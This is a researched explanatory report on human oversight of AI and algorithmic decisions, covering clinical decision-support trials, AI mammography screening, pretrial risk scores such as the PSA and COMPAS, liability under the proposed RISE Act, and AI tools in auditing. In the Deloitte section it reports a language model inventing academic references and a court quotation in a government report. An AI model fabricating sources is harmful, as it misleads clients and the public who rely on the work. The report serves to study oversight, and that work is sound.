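*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a follow-up trial that tested a remedy with 72 doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy score on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a coloured light and a rating from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the plausible range was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

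The warning lights are useful, but they rely on other models for part of the checking. If all the models make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light next to wrong advice.

### Clinicians who ignore good advice

AI Consult, a program used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, comments only after a clinician has written something. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in Nairobi at which it prompted Njeri to check an infant's heart. Njeri is a clinical officer, a clinician who trains for about three years and sees patients without supervision. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri could check the advice without knowing anything about the language model behind it.

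The program reads the notes, test orders, diagnosis and prescriptions as the clinician enters them. A green mark means it has found no problem, and a yellow bell means it has comments that the clinician may open. A red alert means it has found a serious risk. The clinician must acknowledge the alert before continuing, but may leave the decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. The clinic network had randomly given the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. Outside doctors, who didn't know which clinicians had it, rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Based on the published figures, treatment errors were still common with the tool, at roughly 49 in every 100 visits, compared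 with 57 without it.

Two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool, paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

At first, many clinicians ignored the red alerts. Between 35 and 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether clinicians had the tool or it ran invisibly. Penda then coached its staff, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20 per cent for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent for the rest. In the first month, before this effort, the tool had reduced treatment errors by only about 4 per cent, which could have been chance.

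Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later tested whether AI Consult helped patients get better. Their randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The tool did improve the quality of the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans.

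Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They considered 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The clinicians' responses were less impressive:

| Response to the alert | Number of alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 |
| Followed it partly | 573 |
| Did not follow it | 232 |

The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Penda had not added incentives to use the tool in this trial, as it had in the earlier study. Clinicians were too ready to disregard good advice, so automation bias wasn't the main problem here. The American exemption protects a doctor's freedom to disagree with the software, but this benefits a patient only if the doctor has good reasons for disagreeing.

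Time may be part of the explanation. The median consultation in the Kenyan trial lasted 11 minutes, including everything the clinician had to do for the patient. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes for each written case and still accepted some serious mistakes.

### Screening with one reader or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial tested software that gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas, according to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*. American law would treat the software as a medical device because it analyses images.

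The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the software or to the usual two readers. Its main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors find after a screening has missed them or before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these results:

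| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers wanted to rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more in interval cancers. They narrowly succeeded, as the plausible range went from a 35 per cent decrease to an 18 per cent increase. Screening with AI found more of the cancers without raising more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial had shown a 44 per cent reduction in radiologists' reading work, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

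Besides giving advice, this software determines how much human attention each mammogram gets, much as the Scientist AI guard would determine which cases to refer to a person. No radiologist has to approve this, but a radiologist still reads every mammogram.

MASAI measured how well the radiologists and the software found cancer together. It didn't test whether a particular radiologist would reject a wrong mark, but the combined result is arguably more important to a patient. A hospital can use such a trial to justify the system even if none of its staff can explain a risk score. The FDA's exemption doesn't require a trial of patient outcomes, since software can qualify on the quality of its explanations.

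### Losing the skill to check

Doctors who use AI every day may become worse at working without it. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues covered colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland that had introduced software to mark possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

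The doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. At the lower rate, about one patient in seventeen might have had an adenoma that went unnoticed. Because the study was observational, changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. Agweyu and colleagues cite the study as a reason to examine how AI tools affect skills over a longer period.

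At Penda, by contrast, the share of visits in which the program's first comment was a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who saw the alerts, but didn't fall among the others. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes.

The order of work might account for the difference. A Penda clinician must decide before seeing the program's comments, which is one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggested for people who supervise agents. The colonoscopy software marks the screen while the doctor is still looking. Nobody has compared the two arrangements directly, and better note-taking is a different skill from spotting a growth on a moving image.

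### When the doctor makes the software worse

Keeping a doctor in charge doesn't guarantee the most accurate decision. In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. This second difference was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis, and there were signs of gains in creating text or images. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

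Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose software gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, and a doctor working alone gets 80. The doctor reviews the software's answers and changes 15 of them, correcting 5 mistakes but replacing 10 right answers with wrong ones:

90 + 5 − 10 = 85

The doctor has improved on 80 but would have done better to accept all of the software's advice. Changing answers helps only if the doctor corrects more mistakes than he or she introduces. This gets harder as the software improves, because there are fewer mistakes to find.

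The experiments in that analysis predate the current models. An early trial of a language model found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had 50 doctors work through written cases, half of them with access to the model. Access didn't significantly improve their scores, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only conventional resources.

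The larger trials since then, MASAI and the Penda studies, can show that AI helps clinicians, but not whether clinicians improve on the AI. They compared clinicians using AI with clinicians working without it, and none had a group of patients whom the software handled alone. The trial of warning lights suggests that doctors do better when something helps them tell good advice from bad.

If software became reliably better at a diagnostic task than the doctors who review its advice, accuracy would no longer be a reason to require their approval. Patients would still need someone to explain the decision and compensate them for a mistake. A hospital could do both without asking a doctor to sign each diagnosis.

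### Who pays when the doctor follows or rejects the advice

Neither following a program's advice nor rejecting it is a complete defence to a negligence claim. Suppose a program recommends a blood thinner after a hip operation. The doctor agrees, and the patient bleeds badly from an ulcer mentioned in the notes. The court would ask whether a careful doctor would have refused the drug. If the doctor instead rejects the recommendation and the patient develops a dangerous clot, the court would ask whether a careful doctor would have prescribed it.

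The software can still affect the case, because it leaves a record. A doctor who dismissed a red alert and turned out to be wrong may have to explain that decision to a court, but nothing records the mistakes a doctor prevented by distrusting the program. Doctors may therefore feel safer following the advice, even when their own judgement is better. If most doctors come to use such programs, a patient might also argue that a doctor was careless not to consult one.

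American courts haven't settled these questions. One speaker at an American Medical Association (AMA) panel warned that doctors could face more malpractice claims over bad AI recommendations because there were no clear precedents (Medical Economics, *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*). Patients may also be able to sue the clinic or the developer.

### The RISE Act

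In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced a bill that would remove many claims against developers. The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, covers errors by AI products that a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses in serving a client. The developer would be immune from civil liability for such errors if it did three things:

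- publish a model card, a document describing the product's training data, test results, intended uses, limits and safeguards;
- publish the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the product's behaviour, leaving out only trade secrets unrelated to safety and justifying each omission;
- give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, the ways the product fails and the work it suits.

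The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and people could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The developer would have 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new type of failure. If it missed the deadline, it would lose its immunity for later harm that the missing update caused. The Act would override state law, which governs most American injury claims.

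The bill hasn't become law, and its planned effective date, 1 December 2025, has passed. In April 2026, AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) listed no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction. The bill was still in committee that June, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview*.

Lummis argues in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals already have a duty to verify what their tools produce and to stand behind their advice. Disclosure would help them choose tools sensibly, and predictable rules would encourage developers to make safer products. The disclosures would be valuable because a doctor who knows that a program often misses heart defects in infants can check for them with a stethoscope.

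The main objection is that the bill puts the risk on the doctor, the person least able to inspect the model. A model card might show that a program is wrong in 3 per cent of cases, but not whether the patient in the room is one of them. Unlike a doctor, a developer can run the program on a million test cases and correct a recurring fault. Immunity gives the developer less financial reason to look for faults it doesn't yet know about. Like some people who supervise self-driving cars, doctors could take the blame for machine errors they had little chance of correcting.

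The AMA had objected to a similar allocation of risk before the bill existed. In an interview quoted by AAPM (2023), an association of medical physicists, AMA president Jesse Ehrenfeld criticised a different federal proposal, which he said would hold doctors solely liable for relying on an algorithm. He argued that liability should rest with those best able to reduce the risk, who are often not the end users. Doctors would obviously benefit from this approach, but it is also a sensible way to prevent accidents.

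Suppose a patient suffers $1 million of harm, and a court finds the developer 70 per cent to blame and the doctor 30 per cent. If the developer is immune, the result may depend on how the state divides liability:

| | Developer pays | Doctor pays | Patient is left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| No immunity, each pays its share | $700,000 | $300,000 | No loss |
| Immunity, each pays its share | $0 | $300,000 | A $700,000 loss |
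| Immunity, the doctor owes the full amount | $0 | $1,000,000 | No loss |

The bill doesn't specify who should bear the missing $700,000. If the doctor did nothing wrong, the patient may have nobody left to sue. European law, by contrast, is making software companies liable for defective products regardless of fault.

Doctors are better placed to catch some mistakes, and developers others. The doctor can examine the patient and read the notes, so it is reasonable to hold the doctor responsible for prescribing a blood thinner to someone with a recorded ulcer. If the program consistently calculates the wrong dose for patients with poor kidney function, the developer is much more likely to find out. Congress could limit developers' immunity to errors that a competent professional had the time and information to catch. Developers would still have to pay for mistakes that only they could have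 found. They would have less certainty than Lummis wants to give them, because courts would have to decide which errors the immunity covered.

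## Pretrial risk scores: judges who may overrule the number

American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone before trial. The person has not been convicted, so the judge needs a good reason to keep them in jail, usually a risk that they will miss court dates or commit a crime if released. The score estimates these risks, and the judge is free to ignore it.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of these scores, is a very narrow tool that only adds up points. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*.

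### Scoring one defendant

The PSA uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal history, but not race or sex. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for failure to appear in court, another for a new arrest, and a flag for a new violent arrest. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists all the weights.

Suppose the police arrest Tom, an invented 30-year-old, for shoplifting. He is awaiting trial on another charge, has one earlier conviction and missed a court date last year. Only four of the nine facts count towards his score for failure to appear:

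| Fact | Possible points | Tom's points |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Any earlier conviction | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 0 for none, 2 for one, 4 for more | 2 |
| A missed court date more than two years ago | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 7 | 4 |

A second table converts the total to the final scale. Two points give a score of 3, three or four points give a 4, and five or six give a 5. Tom's score is 4.

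Tom's lawyer can see what would change his score. If the record is wrong and Tom did go to court last year, his total falls to 2 and his score to 3. Proving that he had no other charge pending wouldn't help, because a total of 3 also gives a score of 4. To prevent mistakes, courts may not calculate the scores by hand. But they must include all nine results in each report, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), so anyone who reads the report can check the sum.

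The weights are fairly crude. The designers measured how strongly each fact was associated with each outcome, then rounded the results, partly to make scoring easier, according to Stanford Law School (2019). The PSA also gives Tom the same two points whether he overslept or was in hospital, but a judge can ask him which it was.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each local court system has to write its own policy matching scores to conditions of release. Given Tom's score of 4, one county might release him on a promise to return, while another might add supervision. Local officials should answer for that choice, since the PSA's designers didn't make it.

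### The trial in Dane County

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated it for every case. If the case number was even, the judge received a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation. If it was odd, the judge received none of this.

The recommendation was either a signature bond, a signed promise to return, or cash bail, which requires the person to deposit money before leaving jail. The first results covered 1,891 people. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 people in each group, or about 75 per cent, so the PSA seemed to make almost no difference.

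It did affect some individual decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared the judge's choices with the PSA's recommendations, including those the judge never saw:

| The judge went against the PSA | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
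| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge slightly more likely to follow it, whether it was strict or lenient. Some people had to pay bail who otherwise wouldn't have, and about as many avoided paying. Imai and colleagues also found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

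### Outcomes nobody can observe

To find out whether the PSA improved these decisions, the researchers had to count two kinds of mistake. A judge can give a signature bond to someone who is then arrested again, or demand cash from someone who would not have been arrested again without it. Court records show only the first kind, because nobody knows what a person in jail would have done if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

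Random assignment gets around part of it. Let *s* be the share of people who would avoid a new arrest if they received a signature bond. Because the case numbers divided people at random, *s* should be about the same in both groups. Everyone in this share either gets a signature bond or gets cash bail needlessly, so:

needless cash bail = *s* − (signature bond and no new arrest)

Nobody knows *s*, but it cancels out when the researchers subtract one group from the other. The first published counts give these results:

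| Share of all cases | Without the PSA | With the PSA | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new arrest | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Needless cash bail | *s* − 52.4% | *s* − 53.1% | −0.7 |

The combined rate of the two kinds of mistake fell by just under 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In the final version of their analysis, with slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found no significant improvement. The PSA could still be useful, since a simple calculation from the counts gives a plausible range from 9 points fewer mistakes to 5.5 points more. The method also assumes that the PSA affected people only through the judge's decision, which might be false if a judge told defendants their scores.

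### The score without the judge

The PSA never decided a case by itself in the trial, but the researchers knew its recommendation in every case. In the group where the judge didn't see the PSA, the judge's decision differed from its recommendation 284 times. In 195 of those cases the judge chose a signature bond, so the records show whether the person was arrested again. In the other 89 the judge set cash bail, and nobody can know whether it was needed.

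To account for the unknown cases, the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results. Suppose 60 of the 195 people were arrested again. The PSA would then have imposed needless cash bail on the other 135. At best, it would have spared all 89 people in the unknown cases from needless bail, so it would have made at least 46 more needless bail decisions than the judge did.

Using a more refined version of this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, particularly for men and for people who weren't white. The PSA alone wasn't clearly better or worse at preventing new arrests. The judge alone was clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data don't show which was better. This result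 differs from the experiments in which people made good software less accurate by changing its answers.

The researchers also gave the facts the PSA uses to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and it too was harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. The judge also had more information, including a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes details about the person's job and family. The whole analysis covers only about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial, all from one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method until the full results are available.

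### Kentucky's judges

Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in 2011. According to The Intercept (2020), the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By early 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits, a reversal that a six-month trial would have missed.

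Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, separated the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a score. Kentucky had used some form of risk score since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?*, so the recommendations the state later added contained no new prediction. Lenient recommendations still increased lenient bail by 50 per cent in marginal cases, which shouldn't have happened if judges used them only as information about risk.

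Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects a judge's reputation. Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 10 per cent chance of a violent arrest before trial. The judge rates the harm from the public criticism that would follow at 100, and the harm from needless bail at 8. Leniency has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is more than 8, so the judge sets bail. If an official recommendation would halve the criticism, the expected harm of leniency falls to 5 and the judge is lenient, even though the judge's estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

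A judge who grants lenient bail partly because somebody else will share the blame helps the defendant, who may well be harmless, but is less accountable for the decision. Discretion also allowed unequal treatment. Judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score, so the recommendations widened the racial gap in lenient bail. In Dane County, however, Imai and colleagues found little effect on racial differences.

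In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research and finds that these tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. Judges evidently overrule the scores often, and whether they do so well seems to depend on the court.

### A secret score in Wisconsin

Tom's lawyer could check his score because its designers published the weights, but Eric Loomis couldn't check his. Wisconsin prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and cited a report that rated him a high risk to the community, according to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*.

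The rating came from COMPAS, a commercial program. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), refused to share the program's factors and weights. *Pretrial Assessments*, a paper from NAPSA, the American association of pretrial agencies, criticises this policy. Loomis argued that the secrecy violated his right to due process because he couldn't challenge the score's validity. He also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account.

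In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis but restricted how judges could use COMPAS. A judge may consider a score as long as it doesn't determine the sentence and other factors independently support the result. Each report must also carry written warnings, including that the company keeps its method secret and that the scores describe groups rather than individuals. The court upheld his six-year sentence because the sentencing judge had said it would have been the same without COMPAS.

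The first condition is hard to apply because a secret score matters only when it changes the sentence, which is when the defendant most needs an explanation. Suppose a judge is planning a four-year sentence and then reads that the defendant is high risk. The score has no effect if the judge stays at four years, but if the judge goes up to six, the defendant gets two more years in prison because of a number that the judge can't explain.

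Judges also rely on blood tests whose chemistry they can't fully explain, but the defence can question the analyst, and a second laboratory can repeat the test. Evidence of accuracy could partly make up for the secrecy of a risk score, much as a large trial can justify using screening software whose scores no radiologist can explain. If an independent study showed that 60 of every 100 Wisconsin offenders with a certain score committed another crime, a judge could cite it to defend relying on the score. The court noted that nobody had completed a study checking COMPAS on Wisconsin's population.

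Even with such a study, the judge could answer only for choosing to use the score. If COMPAS gave too much weight to one of Loomis's answers, only the company could discover this, and it doesn't have to justify itself at a sentencing hearing. A state that wants its judges to answer for their sentences should buy a score it can publish. Under European law, a score can itself count as a decision if others rely on it heavily.

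### The case against relying on oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) uses Loomis as an example of a wider problem. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how governments should use algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

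Green argues that most evidence shows people can't do what these policies expect. They accept wrong advice, as some of the doctors in the diagnostic trials did, and reject good advice. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. American judges often override risk scores to detain people whose scores favored release.

His second argument is that oversight rules make bad tools look safe. If a court doesn't trust a score enough to let it decide, it needs evidence that judges can catch the score's errors, and usually it has none. The rule also shifts blame to whoever is closest to the decision. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system,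 which the chief had admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green would require an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the tool suits the decision and that staff can oversee it in practice. The agency could use the tool only after public review and approval. Under this rule, Wisconsin would have had to test COMPAS on the state's own population before using it. Instead, the state warned judges that no one had done such a test.

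Evidence from Dane County partly answers Green's first argument. When the judge there departed from the PSA, it was mostly to release people, and the judge's decisions were better than the PSA's would have been alone. Green's second argument still holds, because the judge did no better with the PSA than without it.

### What discretion and appeal can still do

A careful review before adoption can show that a score is accurate on average, but it can't find the mistake in one person's case. Tom's hospital stay isn't one of the nine facts the PSA uses, and no designer could list every good reason for missing a court date. If the judge couldn't overrule the score, the only way to help Tom would be to change the formula for everyone.

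Appeals can correct a judge who uses that discretion badly, and they sometimes change the rules for other people. Loomis lost his appeal, but it led the court to require the warnings in later defendants' reports. Appeals work much better when the judge has given reasons and the scoring method is public. A higher court can see that Tom's two points came from a faulty record, but it can't check whether COMPAS gave one answer too much weight.

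Green doesn't want to abolish judges' discretion. Under his proposal, a government could require evidence before adopting a score and still let judges depart from it. It shouldn't treat the right to appeal as proof that the score is good enough to use, because many defendants lack the money or knowledge to appeal, and bail decisions take effect immediately.

Compensation is harder to get than a correction. American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial decisions. If Tom spends three weeks in jail because of a faulty record and loses his job, a successful appeal may get him out, but he probably won't recover the lost wages.

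## AI for auditors: checking company accounts and AI models

Auditors examine a company's accounts and give an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to matter to investors. A company can sue its auditor over a careless opinion, whereas a defendant can't sue an American judge over a careless bail decision. In Britain a partner of the audit firm signs the opinion in his or her own name. In the United States the firm signs and must publicly name the partner who led the audit. That partner may have to explain the work to a regulator that can impose fines and bans.

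It is therefore unusually clear who is accountable for an audit, but that person may no longer be able to check the work when software does much of it.

### Testing every ledger entry

A company's ledger records the date, amount, description and accounts for each transaction, and usually who entered it. Auditors have traditionally traced a sample of entries to invoices, contracts and bank statements, but software can go through every entry.

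*AI in audit* (2025), from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), describes an invented audit of a listed retailer. The audit firm's tool combines fixed rules, which flag known warning signs such as an odd combination of accounts, with a machine-learning model, which flags entries that are unusual compared with the rest of the ledger. Suppose a clerk enters shop rent of about £4,000 on the first of every month. A rent payment of £40,000, entered late on a Sunday by someone else, would stand out even if nobody had written a rule about rent.

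If staff always use the wrong account for something, the model will classify those entries as normal, and only a rule will catch them. The firm therefore combines the results from the model and the rules into a score, and the audit team must follow up every entry above a threshold.

The FRC's imaginary firm also requires the tool to show which features made an entry unusual, so that the team can decide what evidence to ask for. In the example, the tool flags some entries because their amounts are unusual for their description and time of day. The team finds that the amounts are correct, then realises that the problem may lie in the other entries with the same description, which the tool had not flagged. It checks those and finds that the transactions are genuine but have the wrong description. An auditor who closed each alert after confirming the amount would have missed the wrong descriptions.

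Auditors can test every entry and still have weak evidence about some of them. Software can match every invoice to a shipping record, but if managers invented a sale, they may have invented both documents. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, uses this kind of matching as an example in *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024). It notes that auditors may also need to examine a sample of information from outside the company, such as customers' orders and payments.

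### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a ledger has 1,000,000 entries, of which 100 are fraudulent. A tool catches 95 per cent of the fraudulent entries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones:

- fraudulent entries flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- honest entries flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- share of alerts that are fraud: 95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

The tool classifies 99 per cent of entries correctly, yet more than 99 per cent of its alerts are false, because honest entries outnumber fraudulent ones by almost 10,000 to 1. Even a small error rate on honest entries therefore produces far more false alerts than there are fraudulent entries.

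The tool is still very useful, because auditors who picked 10,094 entries at random could expect to find about one fraudulent entry. But checking all 10,094 alerts at 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, or well over a year of one person's work.

The firm can reduce the work by raising the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, but the tool then catches only 80 per cent of the fraud.

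| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent entries flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Fraudulent entries missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 1,000 |
| Hours of follow-up | 2,524 | 270 |

The higher threshold saves more than 2,200 hours and misses 15 more fraudulent entries. If the missed entries are small expense claims, they won't affect the opinion on a large company, but a single invented sale of £50 million might. In the FRC's example, the firm's specialists set the threshold when they develop the tool, so the partner who signs the opinion is relying on their choice.

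Auditors can also save time by grouping alerts. The PCAOB gives the example of payments that differ from invoices only because exchange rates moved. If 6,000 of the false alarms had that cause, the team could test the explanation for the group instead of investigating each alert separately. Grouping is risky when the entries have little in common, because one fraud could be hidden among many innocent differences.

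Reviewers who have closed a hundred false alarms in a row may stop taking alerts seriously, much as Kenyan clinicians dismissed good advice. This is the opposite of automation bias and can do as much harm. The law firm DAC Beachcroft lists failure to investigate anomalies identified by AI among the liability risks for audit firms. It is much easier for an auditor to explain that a fraudulent entry wasn't in the sample than to explain why somebody closed an alert about it in thirty seconds. A record of closed alerts is good for accountability, but it also gives a firm worried about liability a reason to set a high threshold for alerts, since the firm won't have to explain dismissing an alert that was never raised.

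### What regulators ask for and what they found

The PCAOB's amended standards require auditors to determine whether the entries they identify for investigation, individually or together, point to a misstatement or a weakness in the company's controls. An auditor who tests only selected entries must also consider whether the rest could contain a material misstatement. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. For a company whose year ends in December, they first apply to the audit of its 2026 accounts, which the auditor will normally sign in early 2027.

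The PCAOB wrote these rules for data analysis in general and left AI to later work. It doesn't require firms to use any particular technology. Its inspectors had already found auditors breaking the existing standards when using data analysis tools, both in evaluating flagged items and in judging the reliability of information from the company.

In its 2025 guidance on AI, the FRC asks audit firms to document why they chose a tool, how they tested it and how its results can be explained. A second document, published in March 2026, covers language models and agents. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator and stresses that the human auditor is always accountable.

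The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) recommends that firms decide in advance where an agent must stop for a person to review its work or authorise the next step. Reviewers may need to form their own view first, for example by listing the main risks in a company's accounts before comparing their list with the tool's. The FRC also accepts that a firm may sometimes use a tool that makes more mistakes, if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss something important. A hospital could defend AI-assisted breast screening on the same grounds.

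Correct output can still mislead a careless reader. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool checks contracts for leases and summarises the relevant clauses. An auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract and never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

Britain's six largest audit firms knew little about whether their automated tools worked in practice. FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined how they approved these tools, using information mainly from 2024. All six tested tools before releasing them, though some hadn't written down their policies. They generally counted how many teams used the more popular tools, mostly to manage software licences, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Only two recorded a tool's limitations on its approval form.

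At the time, the firms used generative AI mainly for assistants such as chatbots. By March 2026, the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* listed current and potential uses, including matching documents to samples and classifying contracts.

American inspection results seem more encouraging. Of the Ernst & Young (EY) audits that the PCAOB inspected, 28 per cent had serious deficiencies in 2024 and 5 per cent did in 2025, according to TheCorporateCounsel.net's *AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026). EY credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, including wider use of AI.

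That fall is weak evidence for AI, because EY also changed its training and how it divided the work. The inspections may have changed too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) raises the suspicion, though only a suspicion, that inspectors are under pressure to go easy on the largest firms after cuts to the PCAOB's resources and the arrival of a new board. A firm could settle part of the matter by publishing what its tools found and missed in audits where investigators later established the facts.

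The PCAOB has faced calls to do more about AI. Board member Christina Ho said the regulator had fallen behind and that firms needed clear guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that dozens of letters to the PCAOB put AI near the top of the problems it should address. The new chair, Jim Logothetis, is optimistic that AI will strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job, according to Hood's *PCAOB's Logothetis* (2026).

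### Deloitte's invented references

The Australian government paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. The report, published in July 2025, cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Checking for such errors is much simpler than checking a ledger.

Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors. One clue was a book Rudge had never heard of, attributed to a colleague but outside that colleague's field. In October the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would repay the final instalment of its fee. The firm had issued a corrected report disclosing that it had used a language model. The government department said the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed.

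This was a consulting job, not an audit of accounts, so no partner had signed an audit opinion. But it is a useful example because anyone can check whether a book exists without knowing how a language model works. Deloitte had the expertise and authority to correct the report before delivering it. The refund covered only part of what the client had paid for a document it couldn't rely on.

The FRC's guidance suggests a design that makes this kind of checking easier. In its example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the software numbers the passages and must cite one for every statement in the summary. An auditor can open the cited passage and compare it with the summary in a few seconds. But the auditor still has to read some of the minutes to find out what the summary left out.

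### Looking for hidden flaws in AI models

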